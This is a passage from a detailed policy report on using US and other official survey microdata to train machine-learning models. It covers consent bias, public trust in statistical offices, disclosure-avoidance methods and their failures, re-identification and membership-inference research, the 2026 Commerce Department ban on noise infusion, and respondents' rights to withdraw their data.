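Halving both consent rates leaves the error unchanged, because the error depends on their ratio. A low overall rate makes the file smaller and estimates from it less precise, but it creates no bias unless willingness to consent is correlated with income. In general, the error equals the covariance between consent and income (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the overall consent rate.

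A statistician who knows that each group is half of the population can give the poorer group's records more weight and recover the true $60,000. This works only if, within each group, the people who agree resemble the people who refuse. If consenting members of the poorer group earned $42,000 on average, the reweighted figure would be $61,000, and no one could detect the error from the published file. Statistics Canada found its error for people born in the Philippines only because it had earlier compulsory answers to compare with.

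If the Census Bureau asked ACS respondents for consent to publication only, it would still hold the answers of everyone who refused. It could then measure the bias from leaving them out directly and adjust the weights in the public file. But machine-learning researchers would have to use those weights, because a benchmark that treats every row equally would keep the bias.

### Trust in statistical offices

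Trust in the office that collects the data is likely to affect how people respond to a request for consent. The research organisation NORC surveyed 4,536 US adults between June and September 2025 for the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025). In the survey, 28% agreed that people can trust federal statistical agencies to keep their information confidential, 26% disagreed, and 46% neither agreed nor disagreed. Agreement fell from 31% to 25% over those four months.

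Trust in federal statistics themselves was higher, but varied a lot with education. In September 2025, 40% of adults with a high school education or less tended to trust them, compared with 76% of those with a professional degree or postgraduate study. If consent followed the same pattern, a file based on consent would overrepresent highly educated people, and probably high earners.

In the same survey, about 42% of respondents were not familiar with federal statistical agencies, and only 6% said they had ever used public use microdata. Pollsters would therefore have to explain PUMS to most people before asking their opinion of it, and the explanation would influence the answers.

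More recent polls found that about half of US adults trust federal statistics. SSRS's *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026), a poll of 1,030 people, reports that 47% did in March 2026, down from 53% the previous June. In the American Statistical Association's series, the figure was 51% in September 2026, not significantly different from June 2025. Both questions measure trust in the statistics, but someone who believes the unemployment rate may still object to the publication of her own record.

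British figures are much higher. In 2023, 87% of people with an opinion tended to trust the Office for National Statistics (ONS), according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Public confidence in official statistics*. In 2021, 90% agreed that the ONS would keep personal information confidential, including 92% of people who had taken part in an ONS survey and 87% of others, according to Research Live's *Public confidence in official statistics remains high*. Part of the gap with the United States comes from the form of the question. Leaving out the Americans who neither agreed nor disagreed about confidentiality raises the US figure from 28% to about 52%, still far below the British one.

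### Attitudes to secondary use

People who trust a statistical office do not necessarily trust everyone else who might use its data. In 2025/26, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked adults how they felt about organisations using data to uncover patterns and trends, which is a fair description of training a model. While 72% were comfortable with the government doing this, only 54% were comfortable with businesses doing it. When the question was about using data to make better decisions and deliver services, 77% were comfortable with each. This small change in the stated purpose raised the result for businesses by 23 points, so a pollster could get quite different results for the marketing firm's income predictor depending on how the question described it.

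People who have time to discuss data sharing tend to set conditions for it. Ipsos' *National Data Library report* describes ten focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025 about a British plan to make government data easier to share. Participants wanted to know who would have access and for what purposes, though they warned that too much information would put people off. The government's summary, *National Data Library report* (2026), adds that they expected strict access controls. Only a restricted file, not a public one, can meet these conditions.

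*Let's talk AI* (Waind, Porter and Kashef, 2026) asked members of the British public about using AI on sensitive data inside secure research environments. The existing safeguards reassured participants about their own privacy, but participants still feared misuse of data and AI. They insisted that AI should remain a tool and not make decisions, a position close to the legal distinction between studying groups and deciding about individuals. Small discussion groups are useful for learning why people hold such views but are not suited to estimating how common the views are.

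In a January 2026 poll of 2,010 Australian adults, 74% said government collection of personal data was an important issue to them, and 79% said the same about collection by companies, according to Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026). These figures measure concern rather than refusal, because people who consider the issue important can still agree to take part in a survey.

### Survey answers and AI training

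No known study asks respondents to an official survey whether developers may train AI on their answers. In the closest study, *Hybrid Panels* (2026), Romberg, Gummer and colleagues surveyed 1,201 German residents in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked first about joining an ordinary panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, and then about a "hybrid" panel, in which AI might help people answer, add information or answer in their place. Of the respondents, 83% said they would probably join the ordinary panel and 69% said they would probably join the hybrid one. The share who were "very likely" to join fell from 42% to 26%.

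The question about the hybrid panel did not mention AI training, so the 14-point difference is not the effect of training. A later part of the study described possible panels in more detail and told participants that the AI would learn from their answers. In these descriptions, Romberg and colleagues varied how sensitive the data were, how independently the AI acted and how much the panel paid. People were more willing to join when the AI handled only general information, when it acted only on instruction and when the pay was high. But every description included the learning, so there was no group without it for comparison.

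The study is more useful on who would agree. People who were likely to join a hybrid panel had more positive attitudes to AI than those who were not, were somewhat further to the right politically and were more often men. Education made no difference. A model trained only on willing respondents' answers might therefore overstate how positively the public views AI. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific's users are probably younger, more left-leaning and better educated than the population. They also doubt that every participant understood that the AI might answer some questions for them and so reduce their pay.

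In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg showed each of 157 American Prolific users 12 descriptions of studies in which people would talk to a chatbot about either medical advice or films. The descriptions varied in how the conversations would be handled, including whether they would be used for model training. On average, participants were willing to join 61% of the studies. Anonymisation and requests for further consent made them more willing, while longer storage and wider access made them less so. Using the conversations for model training also increased willingness, which surprised the researchers.

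The wording probably helped. In one version, the data could "improve the general accuracy" of the chatbot's responses, which sounds like a benefit, and in the other, the data would not improve the model. Only 48% of participants picked training future models when asked what such systems do with people's data. Chatbot users also benefit from a better chatbot, whereas a CPS respondent gains nothing from a more accurate income classifier. The findings on storage and access may apply better to public microdata, which stay available to anyone indefinitely.

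The Current Population Survey would be a good place for a more direct test. The Census Bureau could add a sentence about public files and AI training to the letter it sends to a random part of the sample, then see whether fewer of those households took part. Because the survey is voluntary, people could act on their views. At the last interview, the Bureau could also ask each household for permission to publish its record. It would already have the answers of those who refused, so it could calculate the consent bias.

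## How microdata are protected and how often protection fails

Respondents have no say over the public file, so they depend on what the statistical office does to their records before publishing them. The file's legality under Title 13 also depends on this treatment. An office can publish less about each person or change some of what it publishes. The Census Bureau has long done both. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the Bureau to stop changing the data, and the next PUMS file still seems to have no release date.

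### Withholding detail

A survey record might describe a widowed dentist, aged 47, who lives in a town of 9,000 people and earns $612,000 a year. A statistical office can make her harder to identify in several ways without publishing anything false.

| Method | What the office does with the dentist's record | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Deletes her name, address and date of birth | The ability to link her record to other files |
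| Sampling | Publishes a random 1% of the population, which probably leaves her out | Precision, especially for small groups |
| Top-coding | Gives her income as "$400,000 or more" | Differences among the very rich |
| Coarsening | Gives her age as 45–49, her job as "health professional" and her home as an area of 100,000 people | Single years of age, rare jobs, local differences |
| Suppression | Blanks her marital status, or drops her record | Complete data on unusual people |

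Removing identifiers alone protects people the least, since a widowed 47-year-old dentist could be recognised by many people in her town without her name. The other methods protect her better, but they remove the most information from people with rare combinations of traits, whom fairness researchers often want to study. They can also cause software to process the data incorrectly. Folktables converts most missing values to −1, so a model would treat a suppressed answer as a separate category. In Adult, the cap on capital gains makes a cluster of people appear to have made exactly $99,999.

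### Changing the answers

To protect a widowed dentist through record swapping, the statistical office finds a similar household in another area, perhaps one that matches hers in size and ages, and exchanges the two locations. National totals stay the same, but anyone who finds her in the file can no longer be sure that she lives in the area listed. The office keeps the swapping rate secret to preserve that doubt, so users cannot correct for the swapping.

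Synthetic data come from a statistical model that the office fits to the real records. The office might replace only the dentist's income with a value drawn from the model (partial synthesis), or generate every row (full synthesis). Users can find only the patterns that the office built into its model. If that model ignored how income varies with race among dentists, a fairness researcher would find no such variation and wrongly report that as a fact about dentists.

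Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person can affect what the office publishes. Take two versions of the confidential file, identical except that one lacks the dentist's record. A publishing procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of files and every set of possible results S,

P(result in S, with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without her record)

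and the same holds with the two files reversed. For a simple count, an office can achieve this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If ε is 1, the published count is off by 1 on average, and her taking part can make no result more than 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor falls to 1.1, but the average error rises to 10, which would swamp a true count of four.

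The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census tables, but not for the American Community Survey (ACS). Each person row in the ACS Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) describes one person, so the Bureau cannot publish the row nearly intact and also hide whether that person is in the data. It would have to generate synthetic rows that satisfy differential privacy. In 2022, the Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* concluded that "the science does not yet exist" to do this comprehensively for the ACS.

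The same statement acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in PUMS but did not describe them. As a possible remedy, the Bureau was studying a fully synthetic file, with a service that would check users' results against the real records. If this file had replaced PUMS entirely, machine-learning researchers would have trained their models on synthetic records, which would have removed much of the worry about consent.

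### Wrong ages in the public files

Methods that change the data can introduce errors that nobody notices. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) compared public files with tables the Census Bureau made from its fuller internal data. For people under 65, the 2000 census file was never more than 1.5% off. At age 65, the weighted file contained 895,052 women, about 17% fewer than the 1,079,328 in the published table.

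The ACS files for 2003 to 2006 had the same fault. In two of those years, they showed more men than women aged 65 and 66, although women of that age outnumber men. The CPS files from 2004 to 2009 had similarly odd ratios. Some of the missing women were probably listed under other ages, and some may have been listed as men. These errors distorted everything related to age. The 2000 file understated how many 65-year-olds were in the labour force and overstated how many women in their seventies were, which is a problem for research on retirement.

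The Bureau acknowledged misapplying its disclosure controls to the census and ACS files. It would not say which method had failed or reissue the 2000 file, because doing so might help intruders, but it did release a corrected 2006 ACS file. Thousands of researchers had used the files by then, and Alexander and colleagues point out that the Bureau's notes to users were easy to miss and made the problem sound like an oddity in sex ratios.

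The Adult dataset, from 1994, and the 2018 folktables rows fall outside the affected years. But models trained on a benchmark built from 2005 data would have learned from wrong ages, and their accuracy scores would not have revealed it because the test rows contained the same errors.

### How likely an intruder is to find someone

Suppose an intruder, meaning someone trying to find a particular person's record, knows the dentist's area and several of her traits. Four people there, including her, share those traits. The file holds a random 1% of the population, so she has a one in a hundred chance of being in it. About 96% of the time, the intruder finds no matching row (0.99⁴ = 0.961). If exactly one row matches, it is equally likely to belong to any of the four, so the chance that it is hers is one in four. The chance that the file contains her and none of the other three is 0.01 × 0.99³,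 just under 1%.

The answer changes drastically if the intruder knows that she took part in the survey. The Bureau publishes about two-thirds of ACS responses, so the chance that she is in the file jumps from 1% to 67%. Each of the other three still has a 1% chance. Let p be the chance that the target is in the file, q the chance for anyone else, and k the number of other people with the same traits. The chance that a single matching row is hers is then:

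p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)kq]

With p = 2/3, q = 0.01 and k = 3, this comes to 0.66 ÷ 0.67, or 98.5%.

| What the intruder knows besides her traits | Chance she is in the file | Chance that hers is the only matching row | If one row matches, chance it is hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.97% | 25% |
| She answered the survey | 67% | 65% | 98.5% |
| Her row is in the file | 100% | 97% | 100% |

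Sampling therefore protects her well against strangers but poorly against people who know her, because they may know she was surveyed. An ex-husband might have been in the house when the form arrived, or she might have mentioned it at work. Sampling also protects rural respondents less than the table suggests, because the Bureau samples a larger share of addresses in sparsely populated areas.

The dentist is also safer because the intruder may have her age or occupation slightly wrong, and because the Bureau edits some answers. Swapping adds doubt that the intruder cannot remove. If the Bureau had swapped one in twenty households like hers (an invented rate), the 98.5% would fall to roughly 94%. That is a modest gain, but it means nobody can prove from the file alone that a row is hers.

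Four may not be a realistic number either. PUMS has about 250 variables per person, and a person is usually unique on enough of them. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, fitted a statistical model to several datasets, including Adult and US census microdata, and estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly single out 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This estimates how unique people are, and an intruder would still need to know all 15 facts about the target, recorded in the same way as in the file.

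### Reconstructing the 2010 census from its tables

A few tables can reveal individual records if they cover the same small group. The best-known identification test concerns tables, which offices long assumed were safer than microdata. Suppose a block has three residents, two women and a man. Published figures give a mean age of 40 for the block and 25 for the women, and show that the youngest resident is a woman of 20. Anyone can then work out that the other woman is 30 and the man is 70, even though the office published no individual records.

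In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records for the whole country by computing which records were consistent with 34 sets of published tables. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an outsider using only published data could verify that every reconstructed record was correct.

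The records had no names, so the researchers matched them to files that did. An intruder could infer the census answers on race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy. These people lived in fully reconstructed blocks and differed in race and ethnicity from the typical resident.

Critics had already challenged the Bureau's earlier account of this work. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar criticized the Bureau's claim to have re-identified 179 million people, about 58% of the population. He showed that practically infinitely many reconstructions were possible and that each could attach a different identity to the same record. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), objected that the Bureau had no control group. They simulated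 random guessing and found that it would have produced most of the reported matches.

Both objections seriously weaken the figure of 179 million. The figure also depends on the intruder already having an accurate file of names, addresses, ages and sexes, which few intruders have. When the Bureau used commercial data from around 2010 instead, it confirmed matches for about 52 million people, or 17%.

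The objections are weaker against the later results. The objection about multiple reconstructions does not apply in blocks where an outsider can verify the records. Random guessing, or assuming that everyone resembles their neighbours, would do badly for the 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbours. So the threat to those people looks real, though the intruder learns their race and ethnicity, not their income or health.

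None of these percentages applies to PUMS. The census tables covered everybody in blocks that often had only a few dozen residents, whereas PUMS covers 1% of people in areas with at least 100,000 residents. The Bureau publishes the PUMS rows, so an intruder doesn't need to reconstruct them, but attaching a name to one is difficult.

### Tests on survey files

There seems to be no public test of PUMS on the scale of the 2010 reconstruction, which is strange for such a heavily used file. Tests on comparable surveys give some idea of what a determined intruder could do.

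Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *End User Licence to Open Government Data?*, simulated an attack on two British social surveys available to researchers only under licence. They compiled information about people from websites and purchased commercial data, then looked for those people in the survey files. They concluded that such an attack would be possible if the files became open data, as PUMS has been for decades. They recommended running a similar test before any such release.

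A test on NHANES, the American health survey, produced much higher re-identification rates. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, trained an algorithm on part of the movement data recorded by each participant's wearable device, along with basic demographic facts, then used it to match the rest of the data to record numbers. For the 2003–2004 survey, it correctly matched 94.9% of 4,720 adults and 87.4% of 2,427 children.

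An intruder would need movement data with a name attached, for example from an employer's fitness scheme or a phone app. Matching might also be much less accurate with a different device in a different year. So 94.9% is close to an upper limit. But the records were still distinctive even after the agency had removed every conventional identifier, because a week of someone's movements is something like an identifier. The ACS has no movement data, and its risk comes mostly from combinations of ordinary facts.

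### What trained models reveal about their training records

A model can leak information about the records used to train it. In a membership inference attack, an intruder who already has a person's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. The attack typically exploits overfitting, the tendency of some models to make more confident predictions on their training records than on new ones.

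Adult was one of the first datasets used to test membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) attacked an income classifier trained on 10,000 of its rows. When the attack labelled a row as a training record, it was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a shopping dataset with 100 classes, the figure was 93.5%. The Adult model was almost as accurate on new rows (84.2%) as on its training rows (84.8%), so the attack had little difference to exploit.

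That is good news for most people in the file, but an average can hide a higher risk to some, probably including the dentist. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) picks out unusually vulnerable records in datasets including Adult. It shows that an attacker can infer with high precision that some of these records were in the training data, even when the model has not overfitted.

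Models that generate new rows are a bigger risk than classifiers, because their output has the same form as the training data. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used to produce synthetic tables tended to repeat strings of digits from real records. An intruder who saw only the synthetic rows could use this to infer who was in the training data, in some cases perfectly.

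Language models can also memorise a dataset because it is widely published online. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening lines of well-known data files and asked them to continue. For Adult, the models reproduced the next lines word for word. This shows that they had memorised the top of the file, which many tutorials print, but not necessarily all 48,842 rows. The models also made better predictions on datasets they had seen in training than on new ones. For new data, the researchers used the 2022 ACS, which the Bureau had released too recently to be in the models' training data.

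Memorisation of the Adult dataset mainly does scientific damage, because a model that has already seen the answers gets an inflated score. It does little harm to the people in the dataset, since anyone could already download their records, and an intruder who extracts a record from a chatbot still has to work out whose it is. Membership inference is equally pointless against a model trained on all of ACSIncome, because everyone already knows which records it used.

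If a model trained on restricted microdata, such as the confidential ACS answers, repeated the dentist's row, it might reveal her exact income, her town and her real, unswapped location, none of which is in PUMS. Even an intruder who learned only that she was in the training data would know that she had answered the survey, and that knowledge raised the chance of a correct match in PUMS from 25% to 98.5%. A leak from a model trained on the restricted file could therefore make people in the public file easier to identify.

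### The Commerce Department's ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), administrative order DAO 216-26, restricted which of these methods the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use in all the statistical products they publish. The two agencies must prefer coarsening, and may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would largely ruin a product's accuracy or usefulness. They may not use "noise infusion" at all.

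The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. It does not mention swapping or synthetic data, and neither is quite the same as adding random values in ordinary language. But the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* treats both as noise. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's deputy director, Michael Lachanski, justified this at a statistics conference in August by citing the academic literature and the Bureau's own past usage. He argued that swapping changes the values in protected records, so the Bureau can no longer use it for published products.

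| Method | Status for new Census Bureau products |
|---|---|
| Coarsening, including rounding and ranges | Preferred |
| Suppression | Last resort |
| Random subsampling | Allowed |
| Rounding up or down at random | Allowed case by case, but not for the 2030 census |
| Record swapping | Barred |
| Synthetic data as the published product | Barred |
| Synthetic data for filling gaps or testing code | Allowed |
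| Differential privacy and other added noise | Barred |

The Bureau may not randomly alter the dentist's income to protect her, but the exception for filling gaps presumably still lets it estimate her income if it is missing, much as it once assigned random average capital gains to the people in Adult. Users will therefore still get invented values, but to fill gaps rather than to protect privacy.

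The order does not affect published files, so the PUMS files behind folktables will stay as they are. The Bureau can also keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. It plans to move the ACS to the new methods gradually and finish by 2029. The five-year files pool five years of answers, so the next one will combine four years protected under the old methods with one protected under the new, and the 2029 file will be the first without any added noise (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*).

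The department's stated reason is accuracy. Its order makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective", and the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, described the intent as publishing "more or less what it's collected". Officials at the August session said that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain, which could undermine public trust. They also argued that users can allow for coarsening and suppression because, unlike noise, these are visible.

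This view has some merit, and the best evidence for it is the wrong ages in the PUMS files. For years, hidden alterations gave researchers false results, and the Bureau would not explain what it had done. Grouping ages into five-year bands would have made the file less detailed without misleading researchers, but nobody could have used it to study what happens to employment at exactly 65. The error also came from a mistake in applying the method, which the Bureau had fixed by the 2007 ACS file. Jarosz and colleagues report that the officials offered anecdotes but no robust research.

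Data users objected almost at once. In *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families criticized the order for taking effect immediately, without public comment, and for overriding the agencies' technical experts. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both. It is most concerned about small places, such as the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, whose figures the Bureau may have to merge or withhold. Researchers could apply to use the confidential records in a secure centre, but a rural county is unlikely to have the staff or money for that.

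APDU also disputes that the order will make statistics more accurate, since rounding can distort a figure more than well-designed noise does. For example, rounding a count of 14 to the nearest ten gives 10, an error of 4, whereas Laplace noise with ε = 1 gives an average error of 1. With rounding, users know the largest possible error. With noise, they can know how likely errors of different sizes are if the office publishes how much noise it added. The Bureau did this for the 2020 census but has never done it for swapping. The complaint about hidden changes is therefore fair when applied to swapping, but much less so for differential privacy.

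Much of the argument is about who should decide. Several speakers at the August session accepted that the department could give priority to accuracy, but thought that statisticians should choose the method. Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of government data, replies that Bureau staff had already blurred this distinction by presenting the value of ε as a technical matter when it was really a decision about how much risk respondents should bear. He is right about ε, but banning whole families of methods goes well beyond setting an acceptable level of risk or error, which would have been a policy decision.

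Some critics suspect another motive for the order. According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked plans for the 2030 census cite it as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the short form.

The main question for respondents is whether coarsening can make up for the lost methods. The Bureau says that its reading of Title 13 has not changed and that it will still pull a record if it finds that someone could be re-identified. Tax policy researchers Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves disclosure review back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient. The officials also acknowledged that AI tools are creating new ways to re-identify people and making the risk harder to model.

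If the Bureau stopped swapping and published ages in five-year bands, 20 people in the dentist's area would share her traits instead of four. A stranger's single match would then be right 5% of the time instead of 25%. But for an intruder who knows that she answered the survey, such as her ex-husband, the chance of a correct match would fall only from 98.5% to 91%. To protect her from him, the Bureau would have to remove far more detail or publish a much smaller share of the responses.

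### The missing 2025 file

The order disrupted the ACS within two months. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was still determining a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates while it looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for a solution. The tables came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData, a Connecticut data organisation, checked a sample of the tables with small counts and found no conclusive evidence that anything had disappeared (*The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026).

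The Census Bureau released the 2024 one-year public use microdata sample (PUMS) on 4 December 2025, but the 2025 file is late. In mid-October the Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that helps distribute the Bureau's data, noted that the schedule listed the file as "TBD". A notice from IPUMS USA also gives no date. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the new five-year estimates in January 2027, but the 2025 PUMS still appears to have no date.

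It makes sense that the tables came first, since the one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables, and the Bureau can merge categories where counts are small. PUMS relied more heavily on the banned methods, since the Bureau swapped records and, according to Hart, synthesised some sensitive ACS details. Without these methods, the Bureau could protect PUMS records by enlarging the areas, grouping ages into bands, dropping some variables or publishing fewer rows. Any of these would change what folktables can offer. For instance, if the Bureau published ages only in bands, the package could no longer apply its cut-offs at 16, 35 and 90 exactly, and researchers could not compare 2025 with earlier years on the same terms.

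Meanwhile, researchers who need detailed records will keep using the 2024 file and earlier ones, which still contain the noise. The order does not apply to NHANES either, because a different department runs that survey.

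## Whether consent can be revoked and records removed

A respondent who finds out that researchers train models on her answers may want to withdraw them. Whether she can depends mostly on when she asks. A survey office can easily leave her out of a file it hasn't made yet. Once other people have downloaded the file, nobody can reliably retrieve her record, and deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on it.

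Survey respondents' rights under European law depend on the organisation's legal basis for using their data. If it relied on consent, they can withdraw that consent at any time under Article 7(3) of the GDPR. If it relied on a public task or its legitimate interests, they can object under Article 21. Withdrawing consent or objecting often also gives them a right to erasure under Article 17. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), so a paper that used a respondent's data before the withdrawal need not be retracted for that reason.

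### Before the file is made

Few official surveys rest on consent, so most respondents would have to object to the processing rather than withdraw consent. Article 21(6) lets people object to processing for research or statistics on grounds relating to their "particular situation", unless the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. Producing national statistics is clearly such a task, so this exception could easily leave respondents with no effective right to object.

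The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), still a draft, would make it harder to refuse an objection. A controller would have to show that it strictly needs the objector's data at the time of the request. The number of people in the study would be relevant, so a controller with survey records on millions of people would struggle to show that it needs those of one household. Even a controller that passes this test should consider the objector's circumstances. But the draft would also let private organisations refuse if their legitimate interest in the research coincides with a public interest.

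British guidance is less demanding for the office. The UK Statistics Authority's *Statistical exemptions to the data subject rights* (2018), written for government departments, describes Article 21(6) as "not a balancing test". Departments must be ready to demonstrate the public interest, but they need not show that it outweighs other interests.

The right to object mostly protects people who are unusually exposed, rather than people who disapprove of the use. The EDPB's two examples of a particular situation are having a disease so rare that it identifies the person and being related to one of the researchers. The dentist would have a strong objection if her ex-husband worked at the laboratory about to receive her record. If the Pennsylvania commuter merely disliked training classifiers on survey answers, her objection would be weak, because any other respondent could say the same.

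Countries can also remove the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection under Article 89(2) where these rights would seriously impair research or statistics. The EDPB lists Denmark, Finland and Italy among those that have done so. Denmark produces most of its population statistics from government registers, which Statistics Denmark links through each resident's personal number. Residents cannot keep their data out of these statistics by declining to answer a questionnaire, and they have no general opt-out.

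In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on these registers to predict outcomes including early death, treating jobs, diagnoses and moves like words in a sentence. The people in the data had no more say than ACS respondents do. But researchers work with the Danish records on Statistics Denmark's servers and cannot take them away, so if the Danish parliament ever created an opt-out, the agency could apply it to every later project. The Census Bureau could not do this with PUMS.

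The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on health records, will let people refuse secondary use of their records without giving a reason, mostly from 2029. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cites this as an example of an unconditional right to object. Projects that already have a permit may continue after a person opts out.

Survey respondents in the United States have no comparable right. The Privacy Act lets people see and correct the files that agencies keep on them, but agencies can exempt files that the law requires them to keep solely as statistical records. Title 13 and CIPSEA restrict what agencies do with answers but do not let respondents withdraw them. California's privacy law lets residents ask businesses to delete their data, but it does not bind federal agencies or cover deidentified information. A CPS household can refuse its next interview, but refusing does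 not remove its earlier answers.

The commuter may have more rights against a laboratory in Berlin than against the Census Bureau, because she can object to the laboratory's use of her PUMS row if it counts as personal data in Germany.

### While the office can still find the record

Many survey offices keep names and addresses for a while in a separate file, linked to the answers by a code. While that file exists, the office can find and delete a person's record, so the obstacles to removal are legal and practical.

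Article 17(3)(d) lets a controller refuse to erase data if doing so would probably make the research or statistics impossible or seriously impair them. The EDPB reads this narrowly and wants controllers to judge each request separately. Erasing one person's data from a set of many thousands of records will rarely do enough damage to justify a refusal. A refusal is easier to defend in a small study, where each person matters to the result, or in an ongoing long-term study of trends.

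In the draft's example of a justified refusal, a software developer has changed his first name and wants researchers to delete an entry that shows the old one. The EDPB accepts that the researchers may refuse because they are studying the software's history, including who wrote what and when. Almost no survey analysis depends on one identifiable person in this way. On the EDPB's reading, a laboratory that trained a classifier on a million coded records would struggle to refuse the commuter's request.

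A statistical office can also refuse deletion under Article 17(3)(b), which exempts processing that is necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, whether or not a single deletion would damage the results. The deletion right is therefore probably stronger against researchers who receive the file than against the office that made it.

The British guidance again favours the office, though less than its summary suggests. In the summary, the UK Statistics Authority describes data used only for statistics as exempt from erasure, unless the office relied on consent and the person has withdrawn it. Further down, the Authority says the exemptions apply only if granting a request would prevent or seriously impair the work. It gives the example of people removing their data partway through an analysis, and tells departments to record their reasons for refusing a request.

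Data controllers do not always consider requests individually. The University of Leicester's *UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC)* page describes a health study whose participants can leave at any time, but are told in advance that they cannot have their data erased or object to its use. The university reasons that these rights would seriously impair the study. This seems to conflict with the ICO's *What are the exemptions for research?*, in which the British data protection regulator tells organisations not to apply exemptions "in a blanket approach" and says they must comply with a request if they can do so without undermining their research.

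Someone who withdraws consent may not get her record deleted. If the controller has no other legal basis for keeping the data, the EDPB lets it choose between deleting and anonymising them. A survey organisation could therefore respond to a withdrawal by removing identifiers from the record, as it would have done before publication anyway. That addresses a fear of exposure but not an objection to the research itself. Anonymising is itself a use of personal data that needs a legal basis, so she would do better to object before it happens.

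NatCen, a British research organisation, gives respondents to its *Generations and Gender Survey* 14 days to withdraw. In the survey notice, it warns that it may be unable to remove answers once it has separated them from people's contact details. It keeps the anonymised files indefinitely. The withdrawal period is short, but respondents at least know the deadline and the reason for it.

Understanding Society, a panel study run from the University of Essex, interviews the same British households repeatedly, so it has to be able to identify them. *Information on adding HMRC records* (2025) asks participants to let the study add tax authority records on their employment, income, National Insurance contributions and tax credits. The study promises to remind them of their permission every three years, and they can withdraw it at any time by sending a signed letter. The study then stops adding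 records but keeps those it has already linked. Understanding Society's *Privacy Notice* for school records, printed in 2016, has the same rule.

The reminders are a good idea, because few people remember a box they ticked six years ago. But the tax records go back to the 1970s, so the first link could bring in almost all of an older participant's working life. Withdrawing a week later would protect only future years.

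The nearest American equivalent applies to blood and urine samples stored by NHANES. Under CDC's *Consent/Assent and Parental Permission for Specimen Storage and Continuing Studies* (2021), participants who agreed to storage can change their minds at any time by calling a free telephone number. This is possible because survey staff can always link a sample to its participant, although they don't share that link with outside researchers. In an earlier form, CDC defined the extent of this right more clearly by promising to withdraw samples "from future research".

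Removing a stored sample from the freezer does not remove the measurements already made from it. CDC publicly shares the non-sensitive results of studies that use these samples. According to CDC's *Information for Participants*, it either keeps genetic data in a restricted research centre or cuts every link to the participants before making the data accessible. Once those links are cut, nobody could use the survey's identifiers to find and remove one person's data. Participants have no telephone number to call about their interview answers in the public file, which are the data that machine-learning researchers use.

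| Scheme | What a person can take back | When | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations and Gender Survey, NatCen | Her answers | Within 14 days | Anonymised answers, indefinitely |
| Tax records, Understanding Society | Permission for new links | Any time | Records already linked |
| NHANES stored samples, CDC | Blood and urine | Any time | Results already released |
| Danish registers | Nothing | Never | All records |
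| American Community Survey | Nothing | Never | All records |

### After publication

If the commuter asks someone who hosts a copy of ACSIncome to delete her row, the host won't know which row is hers. The Census Bureau could perhaps trace it through its confidential files, but the host has only the public file, which the Bureau designed to prevent people from being identified.

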